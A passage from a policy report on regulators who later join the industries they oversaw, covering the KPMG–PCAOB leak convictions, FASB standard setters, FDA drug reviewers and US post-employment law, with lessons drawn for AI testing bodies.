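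To win the convictions, prosecutors had to show that the inspection lists were the PCAOB's property, because wire fraud means using electronic communications to cheat someone out of money or property. The trial judge thought they were, because the regulator had spent time and money making them. Then the Supreme Court narrowed the meaning of property in another case, *Kelly*, in 2020. In December 2022 the federal appeals court in New York applied that reasoning to a health agency and held that its confidential plans for new rules were not property.

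Prosecutors gave up the following July, and none of the six convictions survives. In the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Motion Information Statement*, they conceded that the inspection lists had value only for exercising regulatory power, and asked permission to drop the charges. The court agreed in December 2023, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*. The judge cleared Holder in March 2024, after she had served eight months. He also threw out her guilty plea to conspiring to defraud the SEC, because it would be unjust to leave her worse off than the two defendants who had gone to trial (Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024)).

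No court found that the leak didn't happen or was acceptable. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 and admitted the facts. The SEC also found that a KPMG partner had tried to use confidential information about a rival firm's inspection to win business. All six accountants lost the right to appear before the SEC, and most lost their professional licences, according to Bloomberg Government's *KPMG Inspection Cheating Case Wraps But Painful Lessons Linger* (2024). The PCAOB tightened security around its data, and KPMG told POGO that it no longer recruits directly from its regulators.

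The outcome of these cases matters for AI testing because a government tester's unpublished questions are also confidential and valuable mainly for regulation. A developer that obtained them could train its model to pass the test. Under the reasoning in these cases, an American official who gave the questions to a future employer might not be guilty of wire fraud, though other laws on confidential government information could still apply.

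### When the inspector changes

The latest PCAOB results illustrate how little a pass rate means without confidence in the inspectors. They found serious deficiencies in 26 per cent of the audits they checked at the four largest firms in both 2022 and 2023, 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025. EY's rate fell from 37 per cent to 5 per cent in two years.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the probability that the overall fall from 2024 was due to chance at 1 in 14,000. The earlier trend would have produced a rate of 14 to 17 per cent. Meanwhile, the Trump administration's SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. The four reports were dated over a span of nine weeks, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. The blog suggests that the board may have removed some staff findings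 after the firms objected, but describes this as speculation about a confidential process.

Nobody has linked the fall to a job offer. If the inspectors did become more lenient, pressure from above would be enough to explain it, as it could be at the American AI testing centre. Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* that the PCAOB's new chair also plans to overhaul the inspections and the board's new standard on audit firms' quality control. Anyone who repeats the hiring studies on later data will have trouble telling whether the firms improved or the inspections became more lenient.

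### Accounting rules and the people who propose them

All these studies concern the enforcement of rules. *Towards an Understanding of the Role of Standard Setters in Standard Setting* (Allen and Ramanna, 2013) examines the rules themselves, which makes it unusually relevant to technical standards, although it deals with officials' earlier careers and not their later ones. It covers 149 draft standards that FASB published between 1973 and 2007. Allen and Ramanna collected the backgrounds of all 39 people who served on the board in that period and of the 41 SEC commissioners who oversaw it.

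They judged each draft on two qualities that accountants regard as fundamental. Relevance means that a figure is useful for decisions, and reliability means that readers can trust it. The two often conflict. For example, a company might record a building at the price it paid in 1980, which anyone can check against the receipt, or at an estimate of today's value, which accountants call fair value. The estimate tells investors more but may be too optimistic.

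Judging the drafts themselves would have let the researchers' own opinions in, so they turned to 908 letters that the largest audit firms had sent to FASB commenting on them. They searched each letter for complaints that the draft would reduce reliability, and for remarks that it would increase relevance. A point that an auditor raised early in the letter counted for more:

score = 1 − (position of the first mention ÷ length of the letter).

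A 1,000-word letter that first complained about reliability at its hundredth word would score 0.9, and a letter that never mentioned reliability would score zero. Auditors have their own interests, since vague figures expose them to lawsuits. As a check, two research assistants with long accounting experience graded the drafts without knowing the study's purpose.

When more FASB members came from investment banking or investment management, the board proposed standards that auditors saw as less reliable and more relevant, partly because those members tended to favour fair value. The researchers expected former auditors to prefer reliability, but found no such link. Boards with more donors to the Democratic Party seemed to lean towards reliability, but that result disappeared once the researchers controlled for careers in finance. No individual was responsible for the findings, which held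 when the researchers left out one person at a time.

None of this shows that the standards were worse. People who have spent years using accounts to value companies may sincerely think that current values are more informative, and they may be right. The evidence also does not show that the members caused the difference. Finance grew enormously over those decades, and a growing industry could have won both more seats on the board and more rules it favored. Allen and Ramanna say they cannot separate the members' own convictions from this kind of political influence. The measure averages everyone in office when a draft came out, so it cannot link a proposal to any one member.

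The effect of a future job would be even harder to isolate, because a member, like Sweeney in Ireland, may hope to return to her old industry. Research on the Federal Communications Commission, the US broadcasting and telecoms regulator, comes closer to separating the influence of a past job from that of a future one. In a 1986 study cited by Lucca and colleagues, Cohen found that commissioners who later took jobs in the industry voted for it more often in their final year. The credit analysts became more lenient at the same point, and lifelong sympathy for the industry would not explain why either group changed just before leaving.

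Allen and Ramanna's method could work for AI standards, because companies and campaigners comment on those drafts too. Researchers could score, say, how strongly developers objected to each proposed test, and compare the scores with the careers of the people in charge. But FASB has at most seven members at a time, all publicly known, and Allen and Ramanna had 34 years of proposals to study. AI bodies have published only a few major drafts, with dozens of contributors to each.

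## Drug reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. Like AI testers, its reviewers judge specific companies' products, but the FDA has done this for far longer. It usually names the reviewers when it publishes an approval, and researchers have used those names to find out where reviewers went next. Only one study seems to have compared the work of reviewers who joined drug companies with that of reviewers who did not, and its results were mixed.

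### What a reviewer decides

A company that has finished testing a drug on people sends the results to the FDA, where a team of doctors, statisticians, pharmacologists and other specialists examines them. The medical reviewers weigh the drug's benefits against its risks, according to Time's *Is the FDA Too Cozy With Drug Companies?* Each specialist writes an evaluation with a recommendation, and supervisors and directors then consider all the evaluations. The FDA approves the drug or sends a letter explaining why it cannot approve the application as it stands. It aims to decide within ten months, or six for drugs that would greatly improve the treatment of a serious condition.

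People who know the process disagree about how much influence one reviewer has. Vinay Prasad, a cancer doctor who has studied reviewers' careers, told KFF Health News in *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma* that reviewers have a lot of autonomy. Joshua Sharfstein, the FDA's second-in-command until 2011, replied that there were so many checks that an individual would find it very difficult to do something inappropriate unnoticed. Sharfstein is probably right about the final decision, but a reviewer can still choose how hard to press a company within one specialism, and colleagues from other disciplines may not notice a question the reviewer left out.

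The checks also depend on senior officials. In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, after the director of its drug centre overruled her scientific reviewers. She had cited a concern that rejection could threaten the manufacturer's survival, according to *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026). This reason for leniency towards a company was unrelated to anyone's next job.

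### Where the cancer drug reviewers went

Prasad and Jeffrey Bien, then both at Oregon Health & Science University, published the first count of reviewers' later jobs in The BMJ in September 2016. They identified 55 medical reviewers who had worked between 2001 and 2010 on blood and cancer drugs that the FDA approved from 2006 to 2010. From December 2015 to February 2016, they searched for these people in the health department's staff records, on LinkedIn, in a database of medical papers and on company websites, according to Mezher (2016), in *FDA and the Public Interest*.

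The researchers found that 29 of the 55 reviewers still worked at the FDA, two of them with a second post elsewhere, and 26 had left. Of those who left, 15 worked or consulted for drug companies, two had other government jobs and one was in academia, according to The Hospitalist's *Analysis raises concerns about FDA reviewers* (2016). Ten of the 15 had industry jobs and seven consulted, including two who did both. The researchers could establish only that the other eight no longer worked for the health department.

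The untraced people leave a wide range for the share of leavers who went to industry:

if none of the eight did, 15 ÷ 26 ≈ 58 per cent

if all of them did, 23 ÷ 26 ≈ 88 per cent.

The range is 27 to 42 per cent of all 55 reviewers. Bien and Prasad said their count was probably too low for this reason.

The study's main limit is that it counted job moves without comparing reviewers' decisions, so it could not have detected impropriety. The Scientist's *Q&A* notes that it found none. The researchers also had no access to rejected applications, because the FDA keeps those documents secret. The 55 reviewers would therefore exclude a strict reviewer whose drugs were all rejected, but almost certainly include a lenient one.

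Prasad wondered whether reviewers who hope for an industry job give companies the benefit of the doubt. He told HealthDay (2016) that cancer reviewers started on roughly $170,000 to $190,000 a year and could earn substantially more in industry. Jason Young, an FDA spokesman, replied that the agency had strong rules to ensure employees work in the public interest. He mentioned confidentiality, a cooling-off period for senior staff and rules against switching sides. Michael Carome of the consumer group Public Citizen thought the FDA was too cozy with industry but accepted that reviewers "have a right to leave".

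*The Revolving Door In Health Care Regulation* (Kanter and Carpenter, 2023) covers people appointed between 2004 and 2020 across the whole Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA. It found that 32 per cent went to industry when they left, while 15 per cent had come directly from it. The biggest net flows to industry were from the agencies responsible for disease control and public health insurance, not from the FDA. The people counted were political appointees, according to Axios' *1 in 3 HHS appointees leave for industry jobs, study finds* (2023). Their jobs usually end with an administration, whereas career reviewers can stay for decades, so the 32 per cent figure is a poor guide to reviewers.

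### Science's investigation of staff and outside advisers

In 2018, Charles Piller reported in Science that many former FDA employees had later worked for or advised companies whose drug approvals they had overseen. This is a closer link than the one Bien and Prasad studied, which was moves to any drug company. According to Medical Xpress (2018), Piller also described a former director, once involved in reviewing drugs, who ran a business advising companies on how to win approval. But we can't tell from these later jobs whether other reviewers would have refused the same drugs.

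The other part of the investigation covered outside doctors on the FDA's advisory panels, whose recommendations the agency usually follows. Piller and a colleague, Jia You, checked a public register of industry payments for 2013 to 2016 for more than 100 doctors who had advised on 28 drugs that the FDA later approved. According to Gizmodo's *Doctors Who Recommend Drugs for Approval Often Get Big Pharma Money After*, about 40 per cent had received more than $10,000 from the drug's maker or a competitor, and seven had received more than $1 million. The totals included research funding as well as personal fees.

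Drug companies pay leading specialists whether or not they have advised the FDA, so these totals mean little without a comparison group of similar doctors who never sat on a panel. Many of the top earners had taken industry money before or during their panel work. Those existing relationships are at least as likely to have influenced them as the hope of a later reward.

The FDA declined to respond to Science about the findings. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the agency must deal appropriately with advisers' conflicts of interest without excluding experts unnecessarily. The top-earning doctors who replied to Science denied that the money showed any bias.

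### Advice to staff leaving for Moderna

Peter Doshi published investigations of two vaccine reviewers in The BMJ in 2023 and 2024. Doran Fink spent his last three years at the FDA working mainly on covid-19 vaccines and then took a job with Moderna. Jaya Goswami reviewed Moderna's covid vaccine and also joined the company afterward. She worked there on a vaccine against another respiratory virus, and Doshi noted that the FDA office she and Fink had left would probably review it (Medical Xpress, *Investigation raises concerns over 'cozy relationship' between the FDA and Moderna*, 2023).

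Doshi then obtained the emails that the FDA's ethics staff had sent the two reviewers about their departures. The staff told them that the law prohibits various kinds of lobbying contact with the government but not other activities, "including working 'behind the scenes'". The advice follows a federal regulation and appears to be standard text. It had also been on the FDA's website since June 2017, according to *Revolving door* (Doshi, 2024).

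Craig Holman of Public Citizen called this a "critical, critical loophole" because a former official can run a lobbying campaign as long as someone else makes the calls. Peter Lurie, a former associate commissioner at the FDA, thought the ethics staff were doing their job by explaining the law, but he worried about former officials directing work behind the scenes, especially on matters they had handled in office. An FDA spokesperson answered that such work is not necessarily direct or indirect lobbying, and that former employees must obey the lobbying disclosure law like anyone else, according to BMJ Group's *Practice highlights “critical loophole” in the revolving door* (2024).

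The emails show what the FDA told two departing reviewers. They are not evidence of how either one reviewed a vaccine, and the advice came too late to change any review they had already finished. The permission may still affect current reviewers, because it makes the prospect of an industry job more valuable.

In June 2024 members of Congress introduced bills to ban former health officials from serving on the boards of companies that make drugs, vaccines and medical devices. None had passed when Doshi's article appeared in July. A ban on board seats would not have stopped Fink or Goswami from joining Moderna, because they joined as employees.

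### Curtis Wright and OxyContin

Curtis Wright was the FDA medical officer who oversaw the review of OxyContin, a slow-release opioid painkiller made by Purdue Pharma. The FDA approved the drug in December 1995. Wright later left the agency, worked briefly at another drug company, and then joined Purdue.

The suspicion centres on one sentence in the FDA-approved label, which said that the tablets' delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". The sentence was valuable to Purdue because it appeared to give doctors an official reason to worry less about addiction. It was also odd for a regulator to accept, since labels normally report trial findings and "is believed" refers to no trial. People who wanted a stronger dose crushed the tablets, which released the drug all at once. The FDA removed the sentence in 2001, and in 2007 a Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty to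 a federal charge of misbranding OxyContin. Prosecutors never charged Wright.

The records show Wright's role in the review, the wording of the label and his later employment. The claim that he accepted the wording because he hoped for a job is an inference. The delay of a couple of years and the job in between make a simple exchange less likely, but an unspoken understanding is still possible. Wright may also have believed the sentence, since many doctors in the 1990s thought that a drug that entered the blood slowly would appeal less to people seeking a high.

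The date when Wright and Purdue first discussed a job matters, as it does for Sampson and Facewatch, but comparing labels would be a better test. If Wright had accepted similar wording for other companies' slow-release opioids, or if reviewers with no later tie to Purdue had done so, the sentence would look like a mistake that the agency shared. Suspicion would be stronger if only Purdue received such wording. The harm that followed is not evidence of motive, because an honest mistake about the drug would have been just as deadly.

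### One attempt to compare reviewers' work

Yang's doctoral thesis in accounting, *The FDA Revolving Door* (2023), is the closest counterpart for drug reviewers to Tabakovic and Wollmann's study of patent examiners. Yang collected the names of 1,738 reviewers from FDA documents and confirmed the careers of 724 of them on LinkedIn. They had worked on 1,121 drug applications that the FDA approved between 2009 and 2019. By May 2021, 142 of the 724, about a fifth, had joined drug companies that had applied to the FDA during those years.

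Yang compared these 142 with the other reviewers, looking at applications from the same company and using three measures:

- **Approval at the first attempt.** Reviewers who later joined industry were no more likely than others to work on drugs that the FDA approved without an earlier rejection.
- **Length of the review.** Their applications took about 15 days longer, against an average of 489 days. Yang treats this as a sign of greater effort, and the difference came from junior reviewers.
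- **Reports of harm after approval.** Their drugs attracted more reports of side effects and other problems. Yang treats this as a sign of a less rigorous review, and here the difference came from senior reviewers.

The split by seniority makes some sense, because a junior reviewer has little power to get a drug approved but can show skill by asking good questions, while a senior reviewer has more power and less time. If Yang is right, the human-capital hypothesis fits junior reviewers and the quid pro quo hypothesis fits senior ones. The extra 15 days certainly don't look like a favour to the company. Yang cites an estimate that each day of delay costs a company $1 million on average, so 15 days would cost about $15 million.

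Both differences were larger when the applicant was near the reviewer's eventual industry employer. They were also larger when the applicant was near the reviewer's old university, but only among reviewers who later joined industry. Like the patent researchers, Yang takes this as evidence that career plans, rather than affection for a place, explain the pattern.

The study could not test the most important comparison, because only 32 of its 7,352 pairings of a reviewer with an application involved a company that later hired the reviewer. Yang therefore left these pairings out of the location tests. The number may be low because reviewers avoided conflicts of interest, which would be reassuring, but LinkedIn profiles may also have omitted some of these moves. Piller reported that many former staff went to companies whose drugs they had handled, which suggests that such moves are less rare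 than 32 pairings imply, although Piller also counted people who only advised the companies.

The measures are rough too. There were between six and seven reviewers in the data for each drug:

7,352 ÷ 1,121 ≈ 6.6.

Review length and the number of later reports of harm are measured for each drug, so everyone on the review team gets the same score. A statistician who joins industry counts as lenient if the drug damages the liver, even if a colleague was responsible for checking that. The number of reports also depends on how many people take a drug and how ill they are. Yang describes adjusting for the number of Medicare patients taking each drug, the type of application and the size of the team, but not for the disease. If reviewers of highly toxic cancer drugs are more likely to get industry offers, the drugs reviewed by people who join industry would have more reports of harm even if those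 reviewers had been perfectly strict.

Yang also found that companies employing people with more FDA review experience won more approvals at the first attempt, and that their new drugs attracted fewer reports of harm. Experience as a senior reviewer was associated with first-time approvals but no clear improvement in the drugs, while experience as a junior reviewer was associated with safer drugs. Yang found no evidence that former senior reviewers were influencing their old colleagues and thinks they helped companies navigate the process. But the figures would look the same under either explanation, as with the audit firms that hired their former inspectors.

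The thesis shows that hope of an industry job may affect reviews, but it offers weak evidence that this happens. Other research does not supply the missing evidence. Forrest and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed studies, published between 1990 and 2025, of influences on FDA approvals other than clinical evidence. They found 15, ten of which mainly measured how fast the FDA decided. The studies covered five kinds of influence, and reviewers' later jobs were not among them. Craven (2026), in *Study highlights difficulty of measuring non-clinical factors*, reports that Forrest and colleagues attribute the small number of studies to the difficulty of measuring informal influence, not to its absence.

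### Leniency that a whole division shares

Comparing reviewers with each other would also miss any leniency they shared. Many cancer drug trials measure something other than survival or quality of life, such as whether a tumour shrinks, because it gives an answer sooner. Prasad told KFF Health News that there is not always evidence linking these substitute measures to better health. When the FDA accepts one for a type of cancer, every company developing a drug for that cancer benefits, so the choice works more like a technical standard than an individual decision. If most reviewers in a division expected to work in industry one day, they might all be slightly too willing to accept such measures, and no reviewer would stand out. AI testers face a similar choice when they decide whether to accept a good benchmark score as a substitute for evidence of safe behaviour in use.

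The FDA could study this much better than any outsider. Bien and Prasad suggested that it use its complete list of employees to trace where reviewers went, according to HMP Global Learning Network. It also holds the rejected applications that outsiders cannot see and each reviewer's written recommendation. A researcher could use these records to check whether people who later joined drug companies had recommended approval more often than colleagues assessing the same drug. The best period to study would end before 2025, when the health department cut 10,000 jobs. BioSpace's *FDA Job Cuts, Key Departures Bring ‘Revolving Door’ Debate Front and Center* quotes Joseph Ross, a Yale professor of medicine, as saying it felt "a bit unfair" to criticise people for leaving the FDA in those circumstances.

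## The United States' post-employment law and its measured effects

The same criminal statute, section 207 of title 18 of the US Code, covers every federal employee who leaves for industry, including patent examiners, drug reviewers and AI testers. Congress enacted it in 1962 and has amended it several times. Its seven restrictions limit what former officials may do in their new jobs, and most concern contact with the government. The Office of Government Ethics, which interprets the statute, explains in *18 U.S.C. § 207* that none of them stops anyone from taking a job with any employer.

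### What section 207 forbids

The permanent ban covers former employees at every level. It applies to what the law calls a particular matter involving specific parties, such as a contract, application or investigation that concerns named parties. An official who worked on such a matter "personally and substantially" may never contact the federal government on someone else's behalf to influence a decision about it, according to the text on GovInfo. The ban applies only if the named parties were already involved when the official did the work.

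A two-year ban covers matters of the same kind that were pending under an official's responsibility during her last year in government. It applies even if she never worked on them herself, so it mainly affects managers.

Senior staff are also banned for one year from contacting their former agency on someone else's behalf to seek official action on any matter, including broad policy and rules proposed after they left. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023), a study of how federal staff respond to this ban, gives the example of a lawyer who leaves the SEC for a law firm. For a year she may not write to SEC staff or sit in on her colleagues' meetings with them, but she may advise those colleagues beforehand and discuss SEC business with Congress or another agency.

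Whether an official counts as senior depends mostly on basic pay, excluding bonuses and the supplement for expensive cities. The threshold is 86.5 per cent of the salary for level II of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for top appointees, which came to $172,400 in 2021. "Very senior" officials face a two-year ban that also covers contact with other high-ranking officials across the executive branch, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the "Revolving Door" in Cabinet Departments*.

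Violations can bring up to a year in prison, or five years if they are wilful. A court can also impose a civil penalty of $50,000 or the amount the person earned from the violation, whichever is greater. The Justice Department enforces the law, and agencies must report possible violations to the Attorney General, according to the regulation on CustomsMobile.

One exception lets a former official contact the government solely to supply scientific or technical information, if she follows procedures the agency accepts. A former tester could therefore explain to her old colleagues how test software works, but could not urge them to disregard a bad result. In a dispute about an AI model, nearly every argument is technical, so it will often be hard to tell whether she is informing her colleagues or persuading them.

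### Job talks and ethics pledges

Federal law also requires officials who are negotiating a job to recuse themselves from matters that affect the prospective employer, according to Open Casebook's *Revolving Doors*. The detailed rules, in eCFR's *Standards of Ethical Conduct for Employees of the Executive Branch*, apply once an employee is seeking a job, even before negotiations begin. Recusal can cover more than section 207 does, because it applies to individual cases and also to general rules that focus on a small, identifiable group of companies.

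Officials senior enough to file public financial disclosures must also notify their ethics office within three business days of starting to negotiate a job. A similar record for Fraser Sampson and Elizabeth Denham would help establish when their job talks began, which is still an open question. However, the public does not receive these notices. Junior staff do not have to file them, and neither do officials who have only received an informal hint about a job.

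Presidents have sometimes set stricter conditions for their own appointees by making them sign an ethics pledge. Clinton, Obama, Trump (in 2017) and Biden (in 2021) each did this by executive order. A president can cancel a pledge at any time, and Clinton and Trump each revoked their own shortly before leaving office, which released the people who had signed. Biden's pledge barred senior appointees for a year from helping others with lobbying they could not do themselves. Trump revoked Biden's pledge on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, and did not replace it at the time. None of these pledges applied to career scientists, who do most of the drafting and testing.

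### Two scientists who join the same developer

Suppose two NIST scientists, a drafter and a tester, leave for the same AI developer. The drafter wrote a general guideline on testing language models for security weaknesses. The tester examined one unreleased model that the developer had supplied under a voluntary agreement. Neither earned enough to count as senior, which is realistic because even the top grade of the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale, ends $23,000 to $29,000 below the threshold for senior status.

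| Rule | The drafter | The tester |
|---|---|---|
| Recusal while seeking the job | Only if the guideline focuses on a small group of companies | Yes, for the developer's model |
| Permanent ban | No, because the guideline has no named parties | Yes, for that evaluation |
| Two-year ban | No, for the same reason | Yes, for any other evaluations she was responsible for |
| One-year ban for senior staff | No, because of her pay | No, because of her pay |
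| Advice behind the scenes | Lawful | Lawful |

A regulator who drafted a guideline for all AI developers can join one of them and, in her first week, phone her old colleagues to ask them to soften a paragraph she wrote. The restriction that applies to her covers only particular matters involving specific parties, which the Office of Government Ethics says are typically proceedings that affect the parties' legal rights or transactions between identified parties. The implementing regulations, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Government Ethics* (2021), exclude general policies and standards such as hers. If her government pay had been above a set threshold, she would have had to wait a year before making the call.

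The strictest rule she faces probably applies before she leaves. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so a guideline aimed at them might count as focusing on a small group. If it did, she would have to stop working on it while she negotiated a job with one of them. A guideline for every organisation that uses AI would almost certainly be too broad for the rule to apply. Her ethics office would also have to decide whether a voluntary document affects a company's finances directly enough to fall under the rule.

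The law permanently bars the tester from arguing with the government about her evaluation, whether for the developer or for a rival. But the ban lasts only as long as the matter does, and developers often replace their models within months. If each new model is a separate matter, she could soon be discussing the successor to the model she tested with her former team. If all the tests under one agreement are a single matter, the ban would still apply. Under the regulations, whether two matters are the same depends on the facts, the parties and the time that has passed, so the answer would depend on how the agreement was written.

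Both scientists may help the company in private. The regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Permanent restriction on any former employee's representations to United States* allows behind-the-scenes assistance as long as the former employee does not communicate with the government or appear before it. The FDA's ethics staff gave the same advice to two departing vaccine reviewers. The drafter could write the company's comments on the next guideline, and the tester could tell its engineers how to contest her own report, provided that someone else dealt with the government. Neither may disclose confidential government information, but both may use their general knowledge of how the testers think. A professional rule for lawyers in Washington in effect makes firms screen former government lawyers from their old matters, but scientists have no general equivalent.

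Congress had reasons for leaving general rules out of the permanent ban. Many people contribute to a guideline, companies can usually comment on the draft, and permanently banning former officials from discussing it would exclude the people who understand it best. Still, the law protects these documents least, even though they affect the most companies.

### Staff who keep their pay below the threshold

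The one-year ban for senior staff starts at an exact salary, so Kalmenovitz and colleagues could check whether people arrange their pay to avoid it. They used federal payroll records for 2004 to 2021, obtained through freedom of information requests. The paper's figure of 22 million employees counts yearly records, so someone who worked for ten years appears ten times. The researchers could follow about 2.85 million individuals.

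They grouped each agency's staff into salary bands $1,000 wide and fitted a smooth curve to the count in each band, leaving out the bands around the threshold. They also allowed for the spikes at the top of each pay grade, where people wait for promotion. The curve estimates how many people would earn each salary without the ban. If some staff avoid the ban, there should be more people than the curve predicts just below the threshold and fewer just above it. The width of the gap above the threshold indicates how much pay people will give up, and how empty it is indicates what share of them do so.

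Staff clustered just below the threshold in 33 of the 166 agencies, including the SEC and the main bank regulators. The average sacrifice was about $6,400 a year, or 7.4 per cent of the average salary. These agencies tended to have wider powers and less supervision than the others. For example, they were more likely to be able to issue rules without White House review and to bring their own lawsuits. They also attracted an average of about $9.6 million a year in lobbying, compared with $6.6 million for the rest.

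The clustering is probably a response to the ban. The SEC was exempt until April 2014, and its staff clustered below the threshold only after the exemption ended. When the researchers repeated the test with a false threshold $20,000 lower, only two agencies showed any clustering. People just below the real threshold had won more promotions than their peers earlier in their careers, which suggests they could have earned more. They were also about five percentage points more likely to leave government than similar colleagues. Among those who left, they were more than twice as likely to become registered lobbyists, though only about two leavers in 1,000 did.

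The share of staff who behave this way is much less certain. The paper estimates that 49 per cent of staff in the 33 agencies respond to the prospect of an outside job. But the estimate comes from people whose pay is close to the threshold, and only 4.3 per cent of the agencies' staff were ever just below it. The method does not measure the plans of a junior inspector, for example. The estimates for individual agencies are also very imprecise. The SEC's is 36 per cent, with a standard error of 33 percentage points.

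A slightly more flexible curve reduces the average from about half to 28 per cent and changes the list of agencies. For example, the Internal Revenue Service drops off and the Department of Veterans Affairs is added. Earlier versions of the study also gave different figures, as Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023) and a July draft show.

| | April 2023 | July 2023 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
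| Agencies with clustering | 13 | 35 | 33 |
| Staff who respond, on average | 32 per cent | 31 per cent | 49 per cent |
| Pay given up | $4,000 | $11,000 | $6,400 |

The clustering remains after all these changes, so it is reasonable to believe that some senior staff value an unrestricted move enough to give something up for it. The percentages are much less certain.

The October list includes the Commerce Department, NIST's parent agency, but not NIST itself. It also omits the FDA, although many FDA reviewers leave for drug companies. The patent office, where examiners favoured future employers, appears only with a wider band below the threshold. Most examiners earn too little for the ban to affect them, so many of an agency's staff can leave for industry without any clustering below the threshold.

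### Fewer rules and less enforcement

Agencies with clustering had about 15 per cent fewer rules that require companies to file paperwork, or about nine fewer given the average of 60 per agency. Companies also spent 2.1 million fewer hours a month complying with these agencies' rules. Kalmenovitz and colleagues take this as evidence that regulators are lenient towards possible employers. It also counts against the regulatory-schooling hypothesis.

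This comparison is weak evidence about motives because the researchers did not adjust it for other differences between agencies. The agencies with clustering include the National Gallery of Art and the US Holocaust Memorial Council, which would issue few rules for companies regardless of their staff's career plans. In the July draft, Kalmenovitz and colleagues acknowledged that the factors behind clustering could themselves reduce the regulatory burden. They also took no position on whether a lighter burden was good or bad for the public.

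A second test compares individual SEC enforcement lawyers paid just above the threshold with those paid just below it, from 2010 to 2017. Before the exemption ended in 2014, the two groups were about equally likely to bring a case in a given year. Afterwards, the lawyers above the threshold were roughly 30 to 40 percentage points more likely to bring one, and the gap also appeared in fraud cases and contested lawsuits. The ban had made a later industry job less valuable to the higher-paid lawyers, so the gap fits the quid pro quo hypothesis.

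However, in the simplest version of the comparison, lawyers above the threshold were about as likely to bring a case after 2014 as before, while those below it became much less likely to. The ban never applied to lawyers below the threshold, so it gave them no new reason to be lenient. The pattern could reflect a general slowdown that the restricted lawyers resisted, or a change in who was in each group. The share of these lawyers paid above the threshold fell from 36 per cent to 6 per cent, leaving only about 60 yearly records for the restricted group after the change. The few who accepted pay above the threshold may have been committed enforcers who never wanted to leave.

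deHaan and colleagues, by contrast, found that SEC lawyers who joined specialist defence firms had been tougher than others. Both findings could be true. The lawyers whom defence firms hire may be the toughest of those who leave, while the wish to leave might still make lawyers less keen to start cases. deHaan and colleagues could not study the decision to start a case, whereas the payroll study records whether each lawyer brought any case in a given year.

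### What the model assumes

The paper's estimates of what would happen if Congress changed the law come from a model, because nobody has tried these changes. The model's central formula gives the share of pay that an official will give up to stay below the threshold:

share given up = (yearly chance of an outside offer × pull of the outside job × share of later earnings lost to the ban) ÷ (discount rate − yearly pay growth).

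With the paper's figures for the SEC, this gives:

(0.118 × 2.8 × 0.029) ÷ (0.10 − 0.018) ≈ 0.117.

That is about 12 per cent of a threshold salary of $185,000 in 2022 dollars, or nearly $22,000. The gap in the payroll data is also $22,000, but this does not confirm the model, because the researchers calculated the pull of 2.8 from that gap.

They then assumed that leniency makes an outside job more attractive, and set the amount of leniency equal to the pull. They did not measure leniency at this stage. A model built this way cannot produce the result the human-capital hypothesis predicts.

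| Change in policy | Modelled leniency | Modelled supply of recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year ban instead of one | 0.5 per cent lower | 0.13 per cent lower |
| No ban | 1.7 per cent higher | 0.18 per cent higher |
| Twice the expected cost of being caught | 50 per cent lower | 4.1 per cent lower |

The April version estimated that a two-year ban would reduce recruits by 0.14 per cent and that having no ban would increase leniency by almost 3 per cent. The July draft lowered the second estimate to 1.3 per cent. All these effects are small, partly because officials can avoid the ban by keeping their pay below the threshold. Under a two-year ban, they would give up roughly twice as much pay to do so. For the Commerce Department, the model predicts slightly more leniency under a longer ban, because people who have given up more pay have more to recover from a future employer.

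In a plain-language summary, Kalmenovitz and colleagues suggest that stronger supervision may do more than longer bans, since officials cannot avoid supervision by turning down a raise. The direction of that result is plausible, but the 50 per cent figure mostly reflects how the researchers chose to model the cost of leniency.

### The same behaviour in Congress

Congressional staff who earn at least 75 per cent of a member's salary ($130,500 on a salary of $174,000) face a one-year lobbying ban. According to PoliSciData, the political scientist Elisa Wirsching found in *Sorting for K Street* (2025) that staff adjust their employment to stay below this threshold and keep access to well-paid lobbying jobs. Her study supports the payroll findings because it covers a different workforce and threshold.

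After Congress tightened the post-employment ban in 2007, a smaller share of the staff it covered became lobbyists, according to earlier research that Kalmenovitz and colleagues cite. But demand for staff outside the ban rose, so some employers hired them instead.

A ban based on an official's duties would be harder to avoid than one based on salary. It would also suit AI better, because the people who write guidelines and test models are often specialists on ordinary pay scales. Kalmenovitz and colleagues suggest another option, increasing the restrictions gradually with pay so that no single raise triggers all of them.

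### How common the moves are and what firms gain

*Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, by Logan Emery and Mara Faccio, maps revolving-door moves across the executive branch, whereas most earlier studies followed a single agency or industry. Other counts depend heavily on whom the researchers include. The Congressional Research Service found that 8 per cent of the Cabinet department officials it studied from the George W. Bush and Obama administrations had been registered lobbyists before or after their service. The share was highest at the Commerce Department (18 per cent) and lowest at the Justice Department (1 per cent). These figures leave out anyone who advised a company without registering as a lobbyist, as both of the invented NIST scientists could.

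Officials with expertise who work close to decisions appear more likely to move into lobbying, according to *Foot Out the Door* (2023). Losing these officials hurts an agency most. Among directors and officers of S&P 500 companies, CLS Blue Sky Blog reports significantly shorter cooling-off periods for people from Congress and the Federal Reserve than for people from the SEC or the Departments of Energy and Justice.

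The gains to employers are clearest in dealings about a particular company, such as the SEC negotiations in which former SEC lawyers helped clients avoid amending their filings. By contrast, researchers who analysed about 2,000 comments from interest groups on proposed federal rules between 2000 and 2016 found no connection between revolving-door lobbying and success. But comments are public and come late in the process, and the drafter in the example could also talk to her old colleagues before the agency published anything.

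### The case for letting officials leave

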